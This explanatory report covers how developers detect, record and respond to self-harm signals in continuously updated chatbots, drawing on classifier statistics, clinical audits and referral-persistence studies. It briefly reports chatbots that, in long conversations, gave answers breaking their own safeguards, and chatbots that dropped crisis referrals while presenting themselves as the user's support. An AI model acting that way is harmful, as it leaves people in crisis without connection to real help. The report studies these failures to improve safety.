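# Duties to monitor and respond to self-harm signals in continuously updated chatbots

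## Self-harm conversations, frequent updates and surveillance after release

Some users of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write to them about suicide or hurting themselves. A self-harm signal is anything in a user's conversations that suggests suicidal thoughts, plans or self-injury. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer by Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes chatbots as de facto mental health support for millions of people, many of whom have never been in treatment. Families and survivors have alleged, some in lawsuits, that chatbots contributed to suicides. Saltz and Leibowicz also see possible benefits in these conversations, since a chatbot may be the only help available to someone in crisis at night.

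Makers of medicines and medical devices have to systematically collect and analyze data on the harms their products cause after release, and act on the findings. This is called post-market surveillance. It is awkward to apply to chatbots because the evidence of danger is in private conversations and the company that builds and runs the chatbot keeps changing it.

### What a person may be disclosing

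Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to a plan with intent to act. Clinicians often grade it with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. *Suicide Risk Assessment and Care Planning*, a guide from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, includes the scale's definitions. The mildest of the five grades is a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up. Clinicians call this passive ideation because the person has no thought of doing anything to cause their death. Ideation is active once the person thinks of killing themselves. In the second grade these thoughts are general, and in the third the person has considered a method but does not intend to act. In the fourth the person has some intent to act but may not have a plan yet, and in the fifth they also have a plan with its details at least partly worked out.

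The scale grades behaviour separately, from preparatory acts, through attempts that the person breaks off and attempts that something outside interrupts, to actual attempts. An actual attempt is a potentially self-injurious act done with at least some wish to die, whether or not it causes injury. Non-suicidal self-injury is a distinct behaviour in which people deliberately damage their own bodies without conscious suicidal intent. Saltz and Leibowicz explain that people often do this to relieve acute emotional pain. Those who injure themselves in this way are still at higher risk of suicide later.

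These differences affect what reply would help. Dialectical behaviour therapy, one of the better-tested treatments, teaches people who self-injure other ways of coping, while acknowledging what the injury does for them. For suicidal thoughts, the therapy may call for more intensive safety planning, in which the person and the clinician write down warning signs, supports and emergency contacts. A chatbot that gives everyone the same crisis number also ignores how severe a person's suicidal thoughts are, which is linked to the risk of an attempt. *The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011) tested the scale in three groups: 124 adolescents who had attempted suicide, 312 depressed adolescents in a drug trial and 237 adults in psychiatric emergency care. Participants who started with intent, or with intent and a plan, had higher odds of an attempt during the study.

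The grades are still imprecise. Giddens, Sheehan and Sheehan argue that the scale misses many combinations of ideation and behaviour that clinicians see, and that some of its wording is ambiguous. Risk also rises and falls, sometimes within a single conversation. A high grade is also a poor predictor of whether any one person will die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. The best predictor is past behaviour, which most chatbots have no record of. A chatbot can at best recognise the state a person describes now, and it may have to revise that assessment a few messages later.

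### The layers of a chatbot

To the user a chatbot looks like one correspondent. In fact several pieces of software produce each answer:

- The model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine which words the model is likely to produce.
- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation.
- A router decides which of several models will answer a message.
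- Memory carries information over from earlier chats.
- Classifiers are programs that assign text to a category, here "possible self-harm" or not. They trigger some action when their score passes a threshold.
- The interface is what the user sees and can do, including notices, buttons and usage limits.

Safeguards against self-harm are spread across the model, the classifiers and the interface. OpenAI reported in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and steer people towards help. Classifiers blocked answers that went against this training, and ChatGPT's interface suggested a break in very long sessions. The model was trained to refer people to a crisis line, so a replacement model has to be trained to do so too.

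The layers also fail in different ways. OpenAI found that some content got past its blocks because a classifier had underestimated how severe it was. The fix was to adjust thresholds, which did not require a new model. The trained behaviour was less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentioned intent, but many messages later give an answer that broke its own safeguards.

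All of this runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can change any layer overnight for every user without anyone installing anything. Here, an update is any change to the product that can alter its answers. ChatGPT had many in 2026. On 3 March, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced a new version of the most-used model, with a smoother tone and fewer caveats. On 5 May, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) introduced another default model for everyone. Free users moved to GPT-5.6 Luna in August (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026) and to GPT-6 Luna from 8 October (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). Someone who used the free version from May to October therefore had at least three default models in about five months. Levytam's *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (2026) reported that the next change was under way for the Chat tab by 24 November.

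Other layers changed in between. In June OpenAI changed memory so that answers to free users could draw on some of their past chats. An earlier update had changed the router to send sensitive exchanges to safer models, as Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* describes. The August announcement included unlimited text chats for free users. This was probably a commercial decision, but it also makes room for the very long conversations in which the safeguards had proved less reliable. A model trained to use fewer caveats may also word its answer to a despairing message differently. Both changes are reasons to test again, although neither is evidence of harm.

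An update can change the model in the middle of a conversation. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.2 models in June, existing threads continued on the matching GPT-5.5 model, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). A person who had confided in one thread for weeks could therefore get the next reply from a different model. Two people using ChatGPT on the same day may also have been talking to different models, because paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months after its successor arrived, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

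### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers test their models before release, and these tests catch many problems. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain why measurement has to continue afterwards in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The same input can produce different outputs at different times. Most tests use controlled settings that lack the variety of real use. Some models can detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. The model is also only one of many interacting components, so a result for the model alone may not hold for the product.

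Realistic test material narrows the gap. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from actual use and on others written by people hired to provoke failures. But the conversations from actual use took place with older models. What a distressed person writes next depends on the reply they just received, so replaying a conversation cannot show what they would have written to the new model.

Medicines, too, usually gain approval before their harms are fully known. BMJ's *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* (2017) explains that most trials are large enough to detect a benefit but too small to detect rare harms. In a review of trials of digital mental health tools, cited in MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025), only 26% of them reported adverse events in their main publication. Adverse events are harmful occurrences during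 or after use, whether or not the product caused them. The MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, wants manufacturers' incident reports so that it can spot trends that reveal new risks. Its examples of danger include therapy chatbots that enable suicidal thoughts.

A test that finds no harm does not rule out a rare one. If a harm occurs with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing none satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is about −3, p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting zero complications in any series of more than 30 patients. In an example from *Estimating Risk when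 Zero Events have been Observed*, the true risk could still be 3% after 100 patients without an adverse event.

To rule out a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, at the usual 95% confidence, a developer would need about 30,000 test conversations in which it never occurs. This may be manageable for a company that can generate test conversations by machine. But a test of that size would more often than not miss a harm that occurs once in 50,000 conversations, which would still occur about 20 times in every million real conversations of the same kind.

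The rule also relies on assumptions that chatbot tests usually can't meet. It requires independent trials, but 30,000 variations on a few hundred scripts are not independent, and they reveal little about situations that nobody scripted. Testers must also be able to recognise harm when it occurs. They can spot a bad answer in the text, but they can't see what the person did after closing the window. The product must also stay the same throughout. After an update, the old trials count only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one, which is uncertain.

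Comparing versions takes even more data. If one version does harm in 1 in 10,000 conversations and its successor in 2 in 10,000, the developer needs roughly 235,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% significance level. Only actual use supplies that many realistic conversations.

### A fixed pill and a changing chatbot

A pill's composition is fixed, so a doctor's report of a bad reaction is relevant to every other patient who takes the same pill, even five years later. Reports can therefore accumulate slowly and still provide useful evidence.

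A chatbot can keep the same name while the model behind it changes. "ChatGPT" has covered all the models above, and OpenAI retuned GPT-5.6 Sol in August without renaming it. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that by 24 November OpenAI had set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 and users were complaining that its replacement was worse. Such complaints are weak evidence about safety, but they suggest that people notice differences between versions.

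When a chatbot is updated often, it is unclear which product a harm report describes. If each version counts as a new product, few versions will last long enough for a rare harm to show up in the data. If all versions count as one product, the average can hide a regression, meaning that a newer version does worse on a safety measure than an earlier one. Reports need to be analysed both by version and across versions, so each record must state which model answered and, ideally, which prompt, memory settings and classifiers were in use.

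### Five duties

Surveillance of self-harm conversations involves five separate jobs, and a developer can do one well while neglecting the next. The first is to detect self-harm signals. The second is for the product to respond to the person within seconds and in a way that suits what they have disclosed.

The other three concern the product and run over days or months. Recording means keeping an account of what happened that someone can later count and compare. Without records, a chatbot could answer thousands of people well and then get worse after an update without anyone being able to tell. Good records may eventually reveal a safety signal, the drug-safety term for evidence across many reports that a product may cause harm. A self-harm signal, by contrast, comes from one user and may have nothing to do with any fault in the product. Reporting means passing the evidence to someone outside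 the company, such as a regulator.

The last duty is to correct the product. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on said the plan for handling an anomaly found by monitoring was often unclear. For a chatbot, the correction might be a new threshold, a reworded system prompt or a retrained model. Each of these is an update, so the developer has to start monitoring again.

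## Detecting self-harm signals in conversations

ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so software has to screen messages first. In the simplest design, a classifier converts one message into numbers that represent its meaning, then scores how likely it is to contain a self-harm signal. If the score is above the developer's threshold, the system flags the message, which may lead to a helpline banner, a more careful answer or a review by a person.

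Classifying each message separately is fast but can miss context, since "I can't do this any more" might be about a maths course. A classifier that reads the whole conversation can use what came before, but it also has to handle a lot of irrelevant text and a person whose state changes as they write. Even that is sometimes not enough, because someone might describe despair on Monday, then open a new chat on Thursday with a question that would look ordinary on its own. To connect the two, the system has to retain some information from Monday. Saltz and Leibowicz report that the companies they discuss all have filters for single messages, and that long conversations are a known difficulty across the industry.

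### Indirect language

Some people say outright that they want to kill themselves, while others say that they are a burden or no longer feel connected to anyone. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a psychological theory in which these two feelings together can lead to a desire for suicide. But many people who feel like a burden are not suicidal, so a classifier that flags every such remark will often be wrong.

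*Beyond the Flag* (2026) tested how well software separates levels of suicide risk, comparing moderation services, which score text for harmful content, with general-purpose language models given instructions for the task. It measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision (the share of flagged texts that are at risk) and recall (the share of at-risk texts that the software flags) are high. Every method did worst on suicidal ideation, with scores from 0.15 for OpenAI's moderation service to 0.32 for a version of Gemini. The moderation services were best at recognising attempts, at 0.71 to 0.73, but they also put too many other texts in that category. There were only 54 examples of ideation, so the exact scores are uncertain. Still, a tool that does well on attempts and badly on passive ideation will miss people when they are hardest to notice.

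Self-harm signals can also come from fiction or from worry about someone else. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, runs a classifier on Claude.ai that flags possible suicidal ideation as well as stories centred on suicide or self-harm. The company's protocol on suicide and self-harm also covers people who want advice on helping someone else, because Anthropic considers that they may need support resources too. This breadth is sensible if the only result is a banner, but it means that the number of flags does not measure how many people are at risk.

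Fiction is still difficult for newer models. In August 2026, the research group Transluce published tests of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they would still help with creative writing when details suggested that the story might be about the user's own suicide.

### How many users show self-harm signals

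The best-known estimates of how often these signals appear come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In a given week, around 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people, based on the IET's figure of about 800 million weekly users at the time. Around 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

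The percentage for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it leaves out most people with a passive wish to be dead. The percentage for messages includes hints and milder thoughts. Neither measures how many users had suicidal ideation of any kind.

OpenAI warned that conversations with self-harm signals are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. Suppose that 0.15% of users are at risk, and that a classifier finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 0.235% of all users. If it wrongly flags 0.2% of everyone else instead, the total rises to 0.335%, an increase of more than 40% with no change in the users. After updating the classifier, a developer could therefore mistakenly see a surge in suicidal users or miss a real one.

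In a study of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the share that counted as mental health conversations depended on how broad the definition was, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. The conversations that only the broad definition captured tended to touch on mental health without concerning an identifiable person or asking for guidance.

Other developers have published few comparable figures. Anthropic found that 2.9% of conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans were affective, but this category consists mostly of interpersonal advice and coaching, so the figure is not a self-harm rate. Anthropic's published percentages for self-harm conversations are test scores. For example, it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single test messages involving clear risk.

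### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces many false flags when it looks for something rare. How many depends on its specificity, the share of users not at risk that it correctly leaves alone. If π is the share of users who are at risk, then

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)).

If 0.15% of 800 million weekly users are at risk, that is 1.2 million people, leaving 798.8 million others. "At risk" here means only that a person's conversations actually contain the explicit indicators that OpenAI counted. With 90% recall, a classifier finds 1.08 million of the people at risk and misses 120,000. With 99% specificity, it also flags almost 8 million of the others, so only about 12% of its flags are correct. Raising specificity to 99.9% reduces the false flags to about 800,000, and about 57% of flags are then correct.

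That improvement requires a better classifier, because moving the threshold of an existing one reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table illustrates this trade-off with invented recall and specificity figures for each setting.

| Threshold | Recall | Specificity | At-risk users missed | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 97% | 60,000 | 24.0 million | 5% |
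| Middle | 90% | 99% | 120,000 | 8.0 million | 12% |
| High | 75% | 99.9% | 300,000 | 0.8 million | 53% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low identifies another 60,000 people at risk, but adds about 270 false flags for each of them. Raising it from middle to high avoids false flags for about 7.2 million people, but misses another 180,000 who are at risk.

The best threshold depends on what the flag does. An unnecessary helpline banner is a small nuisance to someone writing a crime novel, so a low threshold may be acceptable for banners. If a flag sends the conversation to a human reviewer, reviewing 24 million false flags a week would be hugely intrusive and impossible to staff. A developer can use different thresholds for different actions.

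The example counts each user once a week, but a classifier that judges each message has many more chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless messages and these errors are independent. Someone who sends 100 harmless messages in a week then has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag. To keep that chance to 1%, the classifier can wrongly flag only 1 in 10,000 harmless messages.

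### Carrying context between conversations

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system meant to connect a user's expression of despair with a question they ask days later. A model trained for safety reasoning writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier context that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. ChatGPT uses a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps it for a limited time. The notes are separate from the memory that ChatGPT uses to personalise its answers. Mental health experts advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context might be relevant and how long the model should consider it.

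OpenAI tested the May 2026 changes on deliberately difficult scenarios in which the risk became clearer over time. "Safe-response performance" improved by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% in tests that spanned several conversations and used GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. The 39% figure is more relevant to the summaries, because a single long conversation already contains its own history and OpenAI had also changed the model's training. In internal tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

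OpenAI gave no baseline for either gain. A 50% gain could be a rise in safe responses from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10% of test conversations going wrong, or from 10% to 15%, which leaves 85%. If OpenAI meant a relative rise in the share of safe responses, the earlier system failed at least 33% of the tests in long conversations and at least 28% of those across conversations, because the share can't exceed 100% after the gain. The actual failure rates may have been far higher.

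The company's October 2025 announcement was more informative on this point because it published scores for both the new and old models. On more than 1,000 difficult self-harm conversations, OpenAI scored the new GPT-5 model at 91% compliance with its desired behaviour, against 77% for the previous version. Readers can see from these scores that an 18% gain in good responses and a 61% cut in bad ones would describe the same change.

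The summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality, across more than 4,000 evaluations. The factuality average could mean that many summaries had a trivial flaw or that a few were badly wrong. If the scale starts at 1, as many as one summary in six could have received the lowest score. A factual error matters more here than in an ordinary answer because the summary affects later conversations. The model might treat someone as suicidal because of a novel they were writing, or fail to recognize a dangerous request because the summary left out a crucial detail.

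### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

These tests all used difficult cases that someone had selected or written. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six authors, including the first, work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI.

Ash has two separate ways of detecting a self-harm signal. The conversational model is trained to recognise signs of risk and offer crisis resources. A classifier also screens what the user writes, without access to the conversational model's answers or internal state. Within the classifier, a fast model first picks out anything that might be relevant, and a slower language model then checks the result.

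The second stage can greatly reduce the number of false flags. In the example of 800 million users, the fast model might find 95% of the people at risk and wrongly flag 1% of the others. If the slower model then keeps 95% of the correct flags and discards 95% of the false ones, the system still finds about 90% of the people at risk, and about 73% of its flags are correct. This assumes the two models make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, since both could mistake a bleak song lyric for a sign of risk.

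Keeping the classifier separate from the conversational model is also useful when a product changes often. If the developer replaces only the conversational model, it can compare flags from before and after the update, since the same classifier produced both. The comparison isn't perfect, because people may write differently to a different model.

For the audit, Stamatis and colleagues sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. A language model judge read each conversation four times, looking for suicidal ideation or non-suicidal self-injury, and flagged 800 conversations. The classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. In 77 of the 80, the conversational model had offered crisis resources. In the other three, which all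 involved non-suicidal self-injury, the user got no crisis resources from either system.

The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 in 800. The classifier alone did considerably worse. Even if all 456 of its detections were correct, it caught at most 85% of the real cases among the conversations the judge had flagged. One user had explained a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm and later wrote only in the code. The classifier missed these messages, but the conversational model recognised their meaning and offered help.

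The 0.38% also covers only what the judge flagged. To look for cases it had missed, clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing the judge's decisions. They found a genuine self-harm signal in six, and the conversational model had offered crisis resources in all six. The judge had flagged those six and five of the other 594, giving it a specificity of 99.2% and a precision of 55%.

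Six cases are too few to establish much about the judge's recall, which has a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 100%. The authors also used the rule of three to put an upper limit of 0.5% on the share of all conversations in which Ash failed to respond to a self-harm signal. But only 1% of the sample contained such a signal, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean Ash missed half of them.

The judge would not have the same precision on a general-purpose chatbot. If only 0.15% of conversations contained a self-harm signal, and a judge had the same specificity and perfect recall, about 15% of the conversations it flagged would contain one.

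The audit also shows that a shortage of clinicians' time can determine the threshold for review. In September, a conversation went to clinicians if the judge had flagged it in at least one of its four readings and the classifier had missed it. Of the 276 conversations they reviewed, 231 contained no self-harm signal. The clinicians could not sustain that workload, so for December Stamatis and colleagues required flags in three of the four readings. The change probably missed few failures, since none of the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags was a failure. OpenAI seems to have had a similar problem on a larger scale. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

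### Where clinicians disagree

Measuring a detector's accuracy requires a correct answer to compare against, and experts do not always agree on one. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, examined expert agreement for VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. Language models played ten fictional users in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five points, including whether the chatbot detected possible risk and whether it asked about it directly. All the authors work for Spring Health, a mental health company that also employed the clinicians.

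The clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model using the same scoring guide agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81. These are good results for such a difficult subject. But when two clinicians disagreed, most often one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm", the opposite ends of the rating scale. OpenAI found similar disagreement among its own experts, who agreed on whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time.

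Automated judges also miss some of the worst answers. Depending on the model used as the judge, they caught 77–85% of the ratings in which clinicians called an answer potentially very harmful. A judge that always missed the same share could still be useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot, but here the judge's accuracy depended on which chatbot it was rating. With GPT-4o as the judge, Bentley and colleagues found agreement with clinicians of 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. A new model that answers in a different style might therefore appear safer or more dangerous partly because the judge scores that style differently.

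Indirect signals were hard even to simulate. Bentley and colleagues told the fictional users how openly to talk about suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings matched the intended openness in only 36.5% of cases. Their ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level in 72%, and in most of the mismatches the user sounded less at risk than intended. A test like this can easily contain too few of the guarded, ambiguous conversations that are hardest for detectors to classify.

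In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 43 mental health clinicians and trainees to write messages as fictional clients who gradually disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a stressful event. The participants then rated 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In the first exchange, the model acknowledged the risk an estimated 85% of the time when the client mentioned past non-suicidal self-injury, but only 27% of the time when the client mentioned past suicidal ideation.

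The model seems to have detected disclosures of suicidal ideation even when it did not name them, so the 73% of replies that did not name ideation should not be counted as failures of detection. The odds of getting a specific crisis resource were about 27 times higher for clients who disclosed past ideation than for those who expressed hopelessness. For surveillance, this means that the wording of a reply is an unreliable guide to whether the product detected anything. The study covered one open model from 2025, so its percentages do not describe current commercial chatbots.

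Only one person rated each reply, so Judd and colleagues could not measure disagreement directly and instead reanalysed data from an earlier study that had used the same criteria. Raters in that study agreed most on whether a reply gave a specific resource (0.82, again corrected for chance) and least on whether it directly recognised the risk (0.64). It is much easier to see whether a reply includes a phone number than to judge whether it recognised what the person meant, so developers may be tempted to rely on the easier measure.

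### The privacy objection

People often confide in chatbots because it feels private, but detection turns what they say into health data, such as a score, a flag or a note about their state of mind. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that users disclose intimate information without clear rules on how companies keep it, analyse it or train models on it, and that chatbots lack protections equivalent to US health privacy law. False flags worsen the privacy problem. With a specificity of 99%, the classifier in the earlier example would attach a suicide flag to almost 8 million people a week who had shown no sign of planning or intent.

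Stored conversations may also be read for purposes other than safety. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), the chats were anonymised, but OpenAI acknowledged that some sensitive information might remain visible. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, noted that the European Union's top court had made the company that collects the data responsible for telling users. The project was meant to evaluate models, not to find people at risk, but it gives users a reason to doubt that conversations stored for safety would be used only for that purpose.

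Surveillance could also drive away the people it is meant to find. Many people hide suicidal thoughts from doctors and helplines because they fear being hospitalized against their will. If they thought a chatbot might call the police, they could hide these thoughts from it too, and a classifier can't detect thoughts that people don't write down. In August 2025 OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement.

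One reply is that the software has to process every message to answer it anyway. A classifier can score the message at the same time, show a banner if necessary and then discard the score, without revealing anything to anyone. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI was already scanning for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation material before it began searching for self-harm. If fraud justifies scanning, a risk to the user's life seems to justify it too.

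Another reply is that a user may disclose suicidal thoughts only to the chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman who confided such thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and who later died. Her case is a strong argument for detection but a weaker one for passing information on, because she might not have told the chatbot either if she had expected it to alert someone.

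Storage is harder to defend, though developers can limit it. OpenAI's safety summaries are short and expire, although OpenAI gave no number of days in its announcement. The Ash audit used de-identified conversations from people who had agreed to share them. This left out people who had not agreed, who may differ in how distressed they are or how much they trust the product. Transluce worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to publish a privacy-preserving dataset on how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support, so outsiders can learn something about real use without reading the transcripts.

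The privacy objection is therefore weak against scoring a message and discarding the result, but much stronger against human review and lasting account labels. To find out whether an update has made things worse, a developer mostly needs counts for each version and a sample for clinicians to check. The random sample in the Ash study was 600 of 20,000 conversations. A ChatGPT sample would have to be much larger because self-harm signals are rarer there, but it would still be a tiny share of what people write.

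## Responding to a person at risk

Once a system detects a self-harm signal, the developer's response can range from a gentler answer to a call to the police. Stronger responses take longer and involve more people, and some reveal what the user may have wanted to keep private. The table lists ChatGPT's steps, which OpenAI has described in some detail.

| Response | Trigger | Who decides | Speed |
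|---|---|---|---|
| Safer wording | Signs of distress in the conversation | The model | In the reply |
| Crisis-line referral | Suicidal intent | The model | In the reply |
| Another model answers | A very distressing conversation | The router | Before the reply |
| Break reminder | A very long session | The interface | During the session |
| Human review | Monitoring software finds a possible serious concern | The software | OpenAI aims for under an hour |
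| Notice to a parent or chosen contact | Reviewers share the concern | Reviewers | After review |
| Emergency services | Staff see a threat to a teenager's life and cannot reach a parent | Staff | Not stated |

### Responses that need no human

The model generates the reply, so if it misinterprets the conversation, there may be nothing else to correct the answer. A new version of the product may also respond differently to the same words. This happened when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of prompts, classifiers and settings for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), researchers at the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media sent the same 390 mental health prompts from 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the launch. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of these prompts called for a crisis resource.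 Virtually all replies to the 201 prompts contained a question before the launch, usually a check on the teenager's safety, but only 13% contained one afterwards.

The institute's clinical reviewers still considered much of the content sound, and the share of replies that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. But a chatbot that doesn't ask whether someone is safe has less information when it chooses its next reply. The two rounds of testing were weeks apart, so the difference might be due to the new teen settings or to a change in the underlying model.

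ChatGPT directs people to 988 in the US, Samaritans in the UK and an online directory elsewhere. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share of its replies that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%, although the share with any crisis resource stayed at 88%. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that its own larger-scale data showed more hotline displays to under-18s during the period. Both findings could be true, because the number of displays also rises when more teenagers write about suicide. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources for 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that the experts thought didn't need them. Teenagers who often see unnecessary referrals may stop reading them.

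Even a well-timed referral often doesn't lead to a person getting help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only a minority of people called a crisis line after seeing its details in an online search about suicide. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes but not, on average, behaviour, and willingness to get help tends to fall as symptoms get worse. A crisis line's phone number is still worth giving, since doing so takes almost no effort and some people do call. But counting the referrals a chatbot shows does not measure how many people got help.

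OpenAI said in September 2025 that it would route the most distressing conversations to other models for users of any age (DRG News, 2025). Routing doesn't help if the router fails to detect distress or if the other model responds no better than the original. A developer therefore has to compare the models again whenever it changes either one.

The software can also interrupt the conversation. Khaleej Times reported that OpenAI's safety researchers proposed break reminders after a study of heavy users, but some colleagues thought the study was too small, and the idea stalled for months. In almost 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens, the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers saw two reminders, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of nearly 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat, so a user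 can avoid them by starting a new one.

Ending the conversation would prevent a harmful answer later, but it could also cut off the only support the person has at that moment. Meta told Education Week (2025) that it instead trains its AI models not to have age-inappropriate discussions about self-harm with teenagers and to connect them with expert help.

### After a user refuses help

Nepal and colleagues tested how chatbots respond when someone declines a referral. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. The simulated user began by disclosing passive ideation, active ideation or intent, in words adapted from the Columbia scale. Each time a reply recommended outside help, the user declined it, for example by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. This continued until the chatbot stopped recommending help or the user had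 refused ten times. The user then sent ten lines about medieval history.

In 99.7% of conversations, the first reply recommended outside help, and almost all of these replies named a specific resource. After that, the chatbots differed widely. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help after an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01, so it almost always dropped the referral at once. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

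Persistence in recommending help is, by itself, a poor measure of a good response. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral, but it asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the user changed the subject. GPT-5.6 Luna kept recommending help through an average of 8.17 refusals and asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies after the user changed the subject.

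Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help, only 2% included a question about what was stopping the person from getting it. Nepal and colleagues compare this with gatekeeper training, which teaches laypeople to persuade someone in a suicidal crisis to accept help, partly by working through the obstacles. Repeating the same phone number is unlikely to change the mind of a person who fears being sent to hospital.

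Chatbots that stopped referring users sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support. Claude Opus 5 answered one refusal with "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." This may comfort someone in the short term, but the purpose of gatekeeper training is to connect the person with other people.

The researchers tested two consecutive versions of five product lines, and in all five the newer version was less persistent in repeating the referral. In OpenAI's two lines, average persistence fell by about half. A test that scored only the first reply would have missed this, because both versions gave the referral at the start. The decline may not be a regression, since nobody has established how often a chatbot should repeat a referral. The researchers also tested the models through an API without system prompts, so the consumer apps may behave differently. Still, a developer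 should know when an update has halved its chatbot's persistence, and be able to say whether it intended the change.

### How much human review is possible

Every response so far depends on software. Human reviewers can notice irony, fiction or a change of mood that a classifier misses, but there are far too many conversations for them to read. If the 1.2 million people a week from OpenAI's 2025 estimate each needed a five-minute review, the work would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 reviewers working 40 hours each. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, so the same rate would now mean 1.5 million people and 3,125 reviewers.

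These totals assume that software selects only the right conversations. At the middle threshold in the earlier table of classifier settings, false flags would raise weekly reviews to about 9 million and the staff needed to almost 19,000.

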